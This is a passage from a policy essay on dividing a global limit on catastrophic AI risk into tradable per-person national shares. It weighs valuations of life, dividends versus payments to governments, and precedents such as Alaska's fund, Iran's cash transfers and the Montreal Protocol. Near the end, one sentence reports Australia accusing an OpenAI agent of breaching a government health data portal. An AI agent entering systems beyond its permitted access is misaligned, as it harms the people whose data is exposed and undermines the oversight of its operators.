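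In Jones's model, the optimal spending on safety is nevertheless zero if the total risk is 0.1% and his other baseline assumptions hold. He assumes that spending reduces risk only moderately well, so people would do better to spend the money on other things when the danger is this small. Refusing to sell a unit doesn't depend on how well safety spending works, and its cost is the price the country gives up.

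Jones values an average American's remaining life at about 180 times yearly consumption per person. The third column of the next table applies the same ratio to poorer countries. The last column assumes that the value falls faster than consumption, so that someone who consumes 10% less values safety about 15% less. In 2019 Lisa Robinson, James Hammitt and Lucy O'Keeffe recommended testing this kind of assumption when valuing lives in poorer countries.

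| Country | Yearly consumption per person | Value of avoiding a 0.1% risk | Value if it falls faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $56,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Middle-income country | $10,000 | $1,800 | $750 |
| Poorer country, roughly like India | $2,000 | $360 | $67 |
| Very poor country | $1,000 | $180 | $24 |

Suppose India sells its whole share of a 0.1% allowance to a buyer who uses it, and the share would otherwise have expired unused. Everyone's yearly risk rises by about 0.018 percentage points. This added risk costs each Indian about $64 by one of the table's methods and about $12 by the other. India would receive about $12 per person at the invented price used in earlier examples. The deal is therefore either bad for Indians or roughly even, depending on a technical assumption that economists dispute.

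Each American faces the same extra danger, at a cost of about $1,800 a year by Jones's figure. The cost to all Americans is about $600 billion a year, while India receives only $18 billion. An economist who recommended the sale because Indian lives are assigned a lower dollar value would be ignoring most of the cost, even by that same method.

These values measure what people can afford to pay for safety. A poor woman may value her life as much as a rich woman does but have less money to spend on protecting it. India's government can use these values to help choose between a hospital and a safer road, because Indians pay for both. They are much less suitable for deciding how little a foreign company may pay to endanger Indians.

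But valuing every life at $10 million would make the units very expensive. Using the full allowance of 0.1% would cause an average of 8.2 million deaths a year, at a cost of $82 trillion, or more than two thirds of the world's yearly income. Even at $360,000 a life, the cost would be about $3 trillion. Unless AI brought enormous benefits, developers could not compensate everyone they endangered, and a price they could afford would cover only a small part of the harm.

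Supporters of a sale can compare the deaths it would cause with the lives the money could save. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has estimated that some of the best malaria programmes save a life for around $5,000. India's $18 billion a year would be about $12,000 for each death that its sale caused on average worldwide, enough to save more than two lives at that price. This is a serious argument for selling, especially for a country with many cheap ways to save lives. However, those programmes could probably use only a small part of the $18 billion each year, and some governments would spend the money on something else. The comparison also omits the later generations who would never be born if a catastrophe killed everyone.

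### When might a sale be legitimate?

The treaty could require the seller's parliament to vote on every sale. Before the vote, the government would have to publish the contract and an independent estimate of how much the sale would increase the risk. Citizens would need to be free to campaign against the sale, as Wenar's second condition implies. A sale should last no more than a year, so that a new government could stop selling soon after an election.

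The seller should also be able to withdraw after a near miss, or if inspectors find that the units permit more danger than they had thought. Because a dangerous model can outlast the deal that allowed it, a seller that withdraws would need the power to make the developer switch the model off. Buyers would pay less for units sold with a right to withdraw. They might refuse to buy if the seller could withdraw for any reason, so the treaty should list the permitted reasons in advance.

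People outside the selling country also need some protection. In the three-country example, 30% of the added deaths would be in B, so the treaty could send B's people 30% of the price. It could instead let countries that together have a set share of the world's population block a sale, which would protect people who would rather avoid the risk than be paid for it.

Some people would reject a sale that met all these conditions. Anyone who thinks each person must agree before others may endanger her life would not accept a parliamentary vote instead. Others would say that no payment to people alive now can justify risking everyone who might live later. A libertarian might deny that the government owned the units at all. Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2015) makes a similar objection to Wenar, asking why gold in a woman's backyard should belong to the people and not to her. The objection is weaker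 for AI, because a woman who sold her own tiny share would still endanger her neighbours.

Governments of poorer countries might object to the conditions for the opposite reason. American developers already expose Bangladeshis to whatever risk their models create, without paying them or getting approval from their parliament. A Bangladeshi minister could reasonably ask why her own government needs that approval to sell permission to impose the risk. Her complaint would be a good reason to require a similar vote in the United States before its government bought units or let its developers use them.

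## Should the money go to governments or to individuals?

Even if a parliament votes to sell a country's share, its citizens may see little of the money. Tonga's satellite income, for example, mostly went to a private company. A treaty could specify who gets paid or leave that choice to each seller.

The buyer could pay the seller's treasury, which would spend the money like tax revenue. The government could instead put the money in a sovereign fund and spend only the returns, as Norway does with its oil income. It could also pay every citizen an equal dividend. Or one global fund could bypass governments, charging developers for every unit of risk and paying everyone in the world the same amount.

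A national dividend would leave out people in countries that sold no units, but a global fund would pay them, as compensation does in the three-country example.

### How much would each person get?

Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent sales projected over a year) was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was $50 billion a month later, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Nobody has audited either figure. The two total $131 billion, or about $16 a year for each of the world's 8.2 billion people.

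Anthropic and OpenAI count their sales differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for AI, Anthropic can record all of it as revenue, while OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that OpenAI's figure would be about $70 billion under Anthropic's method. The two companies' total would then be $151 billion, or $18 a person. Actual sales were lower than these run rates. The Straits Times, in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), reports third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. Four quarters at that level would total $108 billion, or $13 a person.

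The companies could not hand over all their revenue, because they spend more than they earn. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter (Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026)), and OpenAI was on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 (CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026)). The next table shows what smaller payments would provide.

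| Part of revenue paid out | Per person per year now | If revenue grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $16 | $160 |
| A quarter | $4 | $40 |
| A tenth | $1.60 | $16 |

These sums leave out Google, Meta and the Chinese developers, which would also need units. Even so, the invented price in earlier examples, $100 billion a year for the whole allowance, seems too high for now because it would take about three quarters of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue.

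Tenfold growth is possible but not certain. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI's combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. But OpenAI's run rate barely changed between the end of September and the end of November. Minval Politika's *Битва ИИ-гигантов*, a Russian-language summary of an article in The Economist, gives 2030 forecasts of $414 billion to $636 billion for Anthropic and $446 billion for OpenAI, which together would be roughly seven to eight times today's revenue. The highest Anthropic forecast comes from Goldman Sachs, which was managing Anthropic's share sale, and the OpenAI forecast is the company's own.

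For someone who lives on $1,000 a year, $16 is a few days' spending and $160 is about two months'. An equal payment is also an expensive way to reduce poverty, because most of the money goes to people who aren't extremely poor. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) estimates that ending extreme poverty would have cost about 0.27% of the world's output in 2023. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts last year's world output at $118 trillion, 0.27% of which is about $320 billion. That is more than twice the two companies' revenue, but it would be only a quarter of their revenue if that grew tenfold.

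### Paying eight billion people

To pay individuals, a global fund would first have to identify everyone. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity. India has shown that a poor country can register people cheaply. Its Aadhaar system holds the fingerprints and iris scans of more than 1.3 billion people, and cost little more than a dollar per person. The system compares each new scan with the existing ones, which prevents most duplicate registrations.

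The fund would need someone trustworthy to run such a register. A developer that pays for permission to endanger people should not also control the list of who gets compensated. In 2023 Kenya suspended Worldcoin, a project that gave people cryptocurrency in return for scans of their irises, over privacy concerns. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded Worldcoin.

Strict identity checks can exclude the people who most need the money. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied what happened when the Indian state of Jharkhand began requiring fingerprint checks for subsidised food. The checks did little at first to reduce theft, and people who had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about a tenth of their benefits on average.

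Each person would also need an account. About 1.3 billion adults don't have one, though many of them could receive money through a basic mobile phone. Accounts should be in each adult's own name, so that a husband can't collect his wife's payment. Parents could receive their children's payments.

A treaty could forbid creditors and governments from seizing the payments. It would be harder to stop a government from cutting food subsidies by the same amount, since it could give another reason for the cut. In a dictatorship, the government may also control the phone network and the identity cards, so paying people directly doesn't entirely bypass it.

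Suppose each transfer costs 50 cents. A yearly payment of $16 would lose 3% to costs, but splitting it into twelve monthly payments would raise the loss to 38%. A yearly payment of $1.60 would lose 31%. The fund could save up small amounts until it owed each person $20, but at $1.60 a year that would take more than twelve years.

### What happened when people got the money

Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to save at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties in a permanent fund. In 1982 the state began paying nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend, which has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found no fall in total employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points.

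Alaska's dividend is popular, but the law doesn't guarantee it. In 1999 about 83% of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to pay for government. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. Governments could likewise cut national dividends from AI shares whenever they ran short of money.

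Iran shows that a middle-income country can pay almost everyone quickly. In December 2010 it sharply raised the subsidised prices of fuel and bread and began paying 455,000 rials a month per person, then worth about $45. The government deposited the first payments before prices rose, so families could see the money waiting in their accounts. More than 90% of the population received the payments, though usually through the head of the household.

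Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei found no evidence that the payments made Iranians work less overall. But the government left the amount unchanged for years while prices rose steeply, so the payments lost most of their value. An AI treaty could avoid this by setting payments as a percentage of the income from shares.

In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households. Dennis Egger and colleagues estimated that each dollar raised local economic output by about $2.50, with very little inflation. In a separate trial, some Kenyan villagers are receiving about 75 cents a day for twelve years, and early results show no sign that they have stopped working. In the United States, a trial that Altman helped fund gave 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than a comparison group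 that received $50 a month.

These trials are good evidence that poor people would use the money sensibly, but the payments were much larger than today's AI revenue could fund. The Kenyan villagers get about $270 a year. If AI revenue grew tenfold and developers paid out all of it, each person would receive a little more than half that.

### What happened when governments kept it

Nigeria earned about $350 billion from oil between 1965 and 2000, in 1995 prices. Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian reported in 2003 that income per person was no higher in 2000 than in 1965, and that the share of Nigerians living on less than a dollar a day had roughly doubled since 1970. They blamed waste and corruption and proposed giving the oil money directly to citizens. A civil war and falling oil prices also hurt the country, so its record doesn't prove that paying citizens directly would have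 worked better.

Brazil allows a more careful comparison, because offshore oil brings some towns large royalties without otherwise changing their economies much. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels found that these towns reported spending much more on things like schools and housing, but residents saw little improvement, and some of the money had apparently disappeared.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and colleagues used data on bank deposits to estimate that about 15% of the extra income from oil in autocracies ended up in tax havens. They found no such effect in countries with stronger limits on their rulers. The case for paying individuals is therefore strongest where people cannot vote the government out. Among democracies, Norway has kept its oil fund largely intact, and Botswana used diamond income to build roads and schools.

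### Equal payments from a carbon cap

The Irish think tank Feasta proposed a similar division of carbon revenue in 2005, under the name Cap and Share. Companies that extract or import fossil fuels would buy permits, and the number of permits would fall each year. Everyone would receive an equal share of the money, so a small number of companies would pay and a very large number of people would be paid. An AI version would have even fewer payers, so collecting the money would be easier than distributing it.

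In 2024, the French economist Adrien Fabre developed the idea into a global plan that would pay everyone over 15 about €44 a month at first. He estimates this would lift 700 million people out of extreme poverty. About 71% of the world's people would gain, because their carbon footprints are below average, and the rest would rarely lose more than 2.5% of their income. Net transfers between people would be about 1.2% of the world's output, or $1.4 trillion a year at today's level, which is more than ten times what Anthropic and OpenAI earn together.

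Fabre's plan also includes a rule to keep middle-income countries such as China from paying in more than they receive. With AI risk shares, most of the money would come from American companies, so a similar exemption for the United States would leave almost nothing to distribute.

Surveys suggest that many people in rich countries would accept such payments. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues questioned more than 40,000 people in 20 countries about a global system of tradable emission quotas. In every country, more than 70% of those who took a side supported it. Most respondents also preferred to divide the quotas by population.

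Fabre, Linus Mattauch and Thomas Douenne then asked 3,000 Europeans and 5,000 Americans about a carbon price that would fund equal payments worldwide. They told people what the scheme would cost a typical person in their country, which for Americans was about $85 a month. Support was 76% among the Europeans and 54% among the Americans. To check whether people were trying to sound generous, the researchers also showed them a list of policies and asked how many they supported, but not which ones. The answers gave no sign that people had exaggerated their support.

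But the respondents had not yet heard an opposition campaign. Canada began returning most of its carbon tax revenue to households in 2019, but many people didn't realise how much they were getting back. The government abolished the tax for consumers in 2025. Voters can turn against a tax even when they get most of the money back, so Americans could easily turn against one that sends most of it to foreigners.

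### Proposals for sharing the income from AI

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares policies for a future in which AI can do all economically valuable work better than people. In the paper's model, production requires both machines and the thinking that directs them. Once AI can do all the thinking and developers can copy it cheaply, thinking is no longer scarce, but chips and robots still are. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of that hardware. This changes which policies would reduce inequality.

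| Policy | What people receive | Once AI can do all the work |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income, funded by a tax on capital | equal cash payments | works if payments rise with income from capital |
| Universal basic capital | a stake in companies' income | works, and the stake grows with the economy |
| Tax on the use of AI models | equal cash payments | raises a shrinking part of the economy's income |

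Income from a share of AI risk could be like any of these, depending on what a unit measures. If units stood for computing power, buying them would resemble paying a tax on chips. If inspectors assigned units to particular AI models, buying them would be closer to paying a tax on AI software. In the model, such a tax eventually becomes unimportant, but the model doesn't include a limit on risk. A strict limit could keep the most dangerous AI models scarce, and developers might then keep paying a high price for units.

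Growiec and colleagues argue that people should not be able to sell or accumulate their stakes, because otherwise ownership would become concentrated again. This happened in Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers for state companies and many sold theirs cheaply. People should therefore not be able to sell their right to future AI dividends either.

Taxes on chips or AI companies mostly raise money in the countries where the chips or companies are located, and Plan A's dividend would come from permits for robots and chips. Nigeria has few chips to tax, but a national share would give its people a claim on some of the income from data centres in Texas. Growiec and colleagues note that companies might move abroad to avoid a national tax on capital, so governments would probably have to cooperate. Their model is theoretical and assumes no AI catastrophe happens.

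### The case for paying governments

Payments too small to help individuals could still fund useful public services if they went to governments. If developers paid out a tenth of their current revenue, each Nigerian could receive $1.60 a year, or Nigeria's government could receive about $380 million. The government could spend this on vaccines and laboratories that detect new diseases, which would also protect people from some AI catastrophes.

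Paying governments can also be more democratic. Voters in India can remove a government that wastes the money, but they would have little control over a global fund in Geneva. Supporters of dividends reply that a government that receives money from abroad has less need to raise taxes, and so less reason to listen to its taxpayers. They would pay citizens first, so that the government would have to tax them to get some of the money. That makes sense at $160 a person, but at $1.60 collecting the tax would cost more than it raised.

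Governments also sign the treaty, and a government that receives nothing from it has little reason to admit foreign inspectors or accept a limit on domestic AI companies. The treaty could let the treasury keep, say, a quarter of the money and require it to pass on the rest. Voters in rich countries might accept any of these arrangements. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* reports an early 2026 survey in which 73.5% of people in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, supported giving 0.5% of their countries' GDP to governments in poor countries, and 70.7% supported giving it directly to people there.

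Governments should decide whether to sell, whoever receives the money. One person who refused to sell would hardly lower the world's risk, so almost everyone would do better to take the payment, even if they all wanted nobody to sell. A government can refuse on behalf of millions of people, which noticeably lowers the risk.

A national dividend would make it harder for a government to refuse to sell its share, because every voter would lose money. A global fund would weaken this pressure. Suppose developers paid $16 a person for the full allowance and India decided to retire its share. With a national dividend, each Indian would lose $16. With a global fund, if the price of units stayed the same, everyone in the world, including each Indian, would lose less than $3.

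## Would per-person shares win developing countries' support for global limits?

If the whole allowance were priced at a hypothetical $100 billion a year, India would earn about $18 billion a year by selling its share. India would then have a strong reason to sign the treaty, but the United States, as the main buyer, would have a strong reason to refuse. The bargain can work only if states with allowances to sell gain more by joining than by staying out, and states that need to buy them prefer paying to having no agreement.

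Safety alone is a weak reason for a surplus state such as Nigeria to join. If a treaty prevents a catastrophe, it protects Nigerians whether or not Nigeria has signed. Members also have to admit inspectors and turn away banned projects. Nigeria would therefore want something that only members receive, such as money or access to AI.

Other countries' cooperation could be worth a lot to the United States. Jones estimates that avoiding a 0.1% risk of death is worth $10,000 to the average American, or about $3.4 trillion to all Americans together. At that value, paying $100 billion a year for other countries' participation would make sense even if it reduced the yearly risk of human extinction from AI by only 30 in a million.

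But that is the most the United States should be willing to pay. If it could get the same cooperation by spending $2 billion on the few countries that might host a banned project, it would have no reason to spend $100 billion. The price depends on which countries the frontier states need, and how much they need them.

### What does a global limit need from countries without frontier developers?

If the United States and China banned a dangerous training method, a developer could continue the work in a third country unless that country's government tracked advanced chips, let inspectors into large data centres and stopped banned projects. A limit would also be easier to enforce if other countries refused to buy AI models from a country that broke the rules.

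Most countries could not host such a project today. Jason Slater of UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, told a panel that roughly 30 countries have most of the world's AI computing power, according to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025). A limit depends much more on those countries' cooperation than on the others', but equal per-person shares would divide the allowed risk by population.

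| Country | Yearly value of an equal share | What a limit would most need from it |
|---|---|---|
| India | $17.8 billion | inspections of its large new data centres |
| Nigeria | $2.9 billion | records of imported chips |
| Malaysia | $0.4 billion | inspections of data centres that foreign developers rent |
| United Arab Emirates | $0.1 billion | inspections of a planned 5-gigawatt site |

Nigeria's share would be worth more than six times Malaysia's, although Nigeria lacks the electricity for a large AI data centre and Chinese developers already train models in Malaysia. A frontier state that only wanted to keep banned projects from moving abroad would pay Malaysia and the Emirates directly, or threaten to cut off their chip supply.

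Poorer countries' support may become more important over time. As better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model, many more countries could host a banned project. Support from countries such as Nigeria therefore matters more for a treaty that has to last twenty years than for one that has to last two.

Some governments hope their minerals will give them influence. At the UN in September 2026, the Democratic Republic of Congo and South Africa both linked AI to their mineral resources. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt and has restricted exports since 2025 to raise the price. But most cobalt goes into batteries, and chip makers need very little, so withholding it would hurt carmakers more than AI companies.

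The frontier states can limit their own developers without a UN vote, but they would want wide support if they asked other countries to accept inspectors or punish a violator. Governments that helped write the rules would be more likely to agree. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the General Assembly that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape."

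The frontier states could find it harder to share power over the rules than to share money. If the United States and China disagreed about banning a training method, other countries' votes could decide whether it was banned. A critic of the AI Futures Project's Plan A doubts that either country would accept this.

Countries without frontier developers therefore have some bargaining power, but most of it belongs to a few dozen governments that could host large AI projects. Nigeria and Bangladesh would depend on those governments to hold out for equal shares.

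### What do developing countries ask for?

Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the UN General Assembly debate, said that 128 delegations had raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) records what many developing countries wanted. Bangladesh's prime minister asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Congo's prime minister backed a proposed fund to help countries build their own AI capacity. India's foreign minister defended every nation's right to develop its own models.

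Several governments were wary of limits. Nigeria's vice-president said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Pakistan's foreign minister took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping."

Governments had expressed similar priorities before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which delegations from 163 countries attended in Geneva in July 2026 (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*). The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions, in which governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first (IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026)).

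In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" and asked for rules that would let everyone share the benefits.

The meeting did discuss safety. It opened with a report in which a new UN panel of 40 independent experts warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's abilities, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

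In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration called for wider access to AI resources and a fair distribution of AI's benefits. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy focuses on skills, data and infrastructure, and an African summit in Kigali in 2025 proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. In its 2023 Havana declaration, the G77 bloc called for technology transfer and opposed technological monopolies.

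None of these requests is for a share of the permitted risk or for income from selling it. Fabro Steibel, who runs a Brazilian technology institute, has proposed something closer to a sharing scheme, called "GAVI for AI" after the alliance that buys vaccines in bulk for poorer countries. It would give countries computing power to use rather than a right they could sell. One group would collect the money, another would decide what to buy and a third would decide who gets the computing power. By his figures, Brazil has only 0.2% of the world's computing power, compared with about 2.6% of the world's people.

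Governments may not have asked for shares of a risk limit because nobody has offered them any. Bąk, Sarin and Mak write in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (2026) that policymakers in Asia and the Pacific have barely begun to discuss catastrophic risk. The African Group proposed contraction and convergence about six years after Agarwal and Narain argued for equal emission rights, so governments could still ask for equal shares of an AI risk limit later.

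Equal shares would also meet some demands governments already make. India could use its 17.8% of the allowance to develop its own models, as its foreign minister wants, and Pakistan would have about 3%. Such shares would address the complaint about gatekeeping better than a treaty that let only today's AI leaders keep developing models.

Permission to build AI is of little use to a country that can't get chips or electricity. The country could sell its share, but a politician in Nigeria, for example, could describe the income as payment for staying behind. Equal shares would therefore probably win more support if they came with access to the models that other countries build.

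### Access, chips or money?

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) examine what frontier states could offer other countries. They suggest making benefits conditional on joining safety agreements, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme offered peaceful nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of weapons. The next table compares tradable shares with the paper's three options.

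| Offer | What the country receives | Main weakness as an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | chips, data, training or technical knowledge | could spread dangerous abilities |
| Access | free or cheaper use of AI models | the supplier can withdraw it |
| Proceeds | part of AI companies' profits or taxes | companies and voters may refuse to pay |
| Tradable shares | permission to create risk, which it can use or sell | the main buyer may refuse to pay, and a sale can raise the risk |

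Cheaper access to AI is the easiest benefit to provide. When the report appeared, a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries, so a discount could help a lot. Governments could also withdraw the discount from a country that broke the rules. But about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection and would gain little.

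Chips would appeal to governments that want their own AI industry, but they are the worst reward for joining a safety treaty because they could help more developers build dangerous models. Dennis and colleagues cite research suggesting that sharing technology with a country that is behind could encourage it to join a race it would otherwise have avoided.

Money is more flexible, because a government can spend it on AI or on something else. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI's original cap on investors' returns was similar, but by early 2025 the company was reportedly planning to drop it.

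Dennis and colleagues discuss five difficulties with all these offers: benefit sharing could be unnecessary, politically impossible, dangerous, contrary to the frontier states' strategic goals, or a means of coercion. Subsidised access might be unnecessary because cheap AI is already spreading through ordinary markets. This objection applies less to tradable shares, since no market pays Bangladeshis for the danger they face.

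Equal shares would be harder for rich countries to accept politically than foreign aid. In 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income, even though donors can choose who receives their aid. Equal shares would go to every country that joined. Iran has about 1.1% of the world's people, so its share would be worth $1.1 billion a year, and Congress would be very unlikely to let American companies pay it.

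Selling shares would not spread dangerous technology the way giving away chips could. Shares would also give poorer countries some protection from coercion. A country that depends on American AI models can lose access suddenly, while a treaty could guarantee its share for decades. But the United States could still punish that country by buying shares from others instead.

Dennis and colleagues raise but do not answer the question of whether countries should receive AI resources in proportion to population. They also suggest treating a role in decisions as a benefit in itself. A UN study they cite covered seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries took part in all seven, and 118 countries took part in none. Developing countries are already asking for seats in decision-making bodies, which would cost much less than equal shares.

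### How the ozone treaty brought in India and China

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited ozone-damaging CFCs, which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year ten extra years to comply. India and China used far less. If both had increased their use to the threshold, they would together have used about 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half the world's 1986 total.

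India and China stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, argued that rich countries had damaged the ozone layer and should pay to repair it. In London in 1990, governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. Rich countries promised $160 million for the first three years, rising to $240 million if India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

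The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members could not buy CFCs from them and, from 1993, could not sell CFCs to them. Members could also restrict imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

Researchers disagree about whether the money or the trade rules mattered more. Elizabeth DeSombre and Joanne Kauffman, who studied the fund, emphasise that India and China refused to join without it. The economist Scott Barrett gives more credit to the trade restrictions, because staying out became more costly as more countries joined.

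The trade rules were already in the 1987 treaty and did not persuade India or China by themselves, which suggests that the money was important. But both countries joined shortly before the ban on sales to countries outside the treaty began, so the trade rules may have helped.

The United States had a strong reason to pay. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would bring Americans about $3.6 trillion in benefits by 2165, compared with $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone. The cost to the United States would be about $21 billion either way. President George H. W. Bush's administration still resisted the fund and insisted that it should set no precedent for other environmental problems.

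Rich countries have contributed more than $4 billion to the Multilateral Fund since 1991, an average of less than $200 million a year. At the invented price, equal shares of AI risk would cost more than 500 times as much, partly because the fund covers only the cost of complying.

The ozone treaty is therefore a better precedent for a smaller offer than for equal per-person shares. Rich countries could pay for inspectors and chip registries and provide cheap access to AI models, while refusing to sell chips to countries that stayed out. That might be enough to win over the governments whose support is most important to a limit. But it would give most countries much less than equal shares would, and it would not compensate them for the danger that remained.

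### Would the frontier states pay?

No frontier state is known to have offered other countries money for permission to create AI risk. President Trump has called the dangers of AI a "hoax." A government that believes this has no reason to pay for safety, no matter how large others think the danger is.

American policy mostly relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would let the government examine frontier models for up to 30 days before release. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) notes that the order rejects compulsory licences. In September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is also voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord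 to 'self-police' AI development*.

Some developers want to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for three steps: outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation among governments. The steps did not include payments to other countries. Later that month, he and OpenAI's Sam Altman urged governments at the UN Security Council to work together.

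After a summit in September, the United States and China also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

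Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the US and Chinese governments to agree on reporting incidents, but not on comprehensive rules for AI. The two governments don't need to pay India or Nigeria to set up a hotline with each other.

Frontier states spend some money on AI in poorer countries. In 2024 the United States launched a partnership that pledged $100 million for training and access, about a thousandth of the hypothetical price of the whole allowance. China has promised to help with infrastructure and access to its AI products. Both offers may win customers and allies, but neither gives the recipient a right to refuse the risk.

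In 2025, the United Arab Emirates, which wants to become a leading AI country, announced a $1 billion initiative for AI in Africa. Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026) reports that the office running it finances Emirati exporters, partly through loans to governments that buy their products. Nigeria would have to repay such a loan, but it could spend income from a per-person share as it liked.

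Recent climate and nature funding also suggests that $100 billion a year is unrealistic. At the COP31 climate summit in November 2026, governments pledged $50.2 million to a fund that helps developing countries adapt to climate change, about a sixth of its yearly target. The United States, Britain and France announced no pledges, according to UA.News' *Climate fund raised only $50.2 million at UN conference*.

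Governments have been more generous to the Global Environment Facility, which pays for conservation and other environmental projects. They pledged nearly $4.4 billion for the four years from July 2026, according to allAfrica's *Global Biodiversity Fund Receives $60 Million in New Pledges*. That is about $1.1 billion a year, which could pay for many inspectors but would cover only about 1% of the invented price. Surveys have found wide public support for global payments, but governments have not offered close to what equal shares would require.

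The United States could become more willing to pay if China caught up with it in AI. The Plan A team argues in a reply that whoever is falling behind in AI has more reason to want a deal than the leader. The United States, which would pay the most under equal shares, is currently ahead and so has less reason than China to want a treaty.

A serious accident could also change American policy. VOA reports that Australia has accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal, so countries without frontier developers already have reasons to complain. After a much worse incident, an American government might value other countries' cooperation enough to pay for it. But it would probably also want a much lower global limit on risk, which would leave the surplus states with fewer units to sell.
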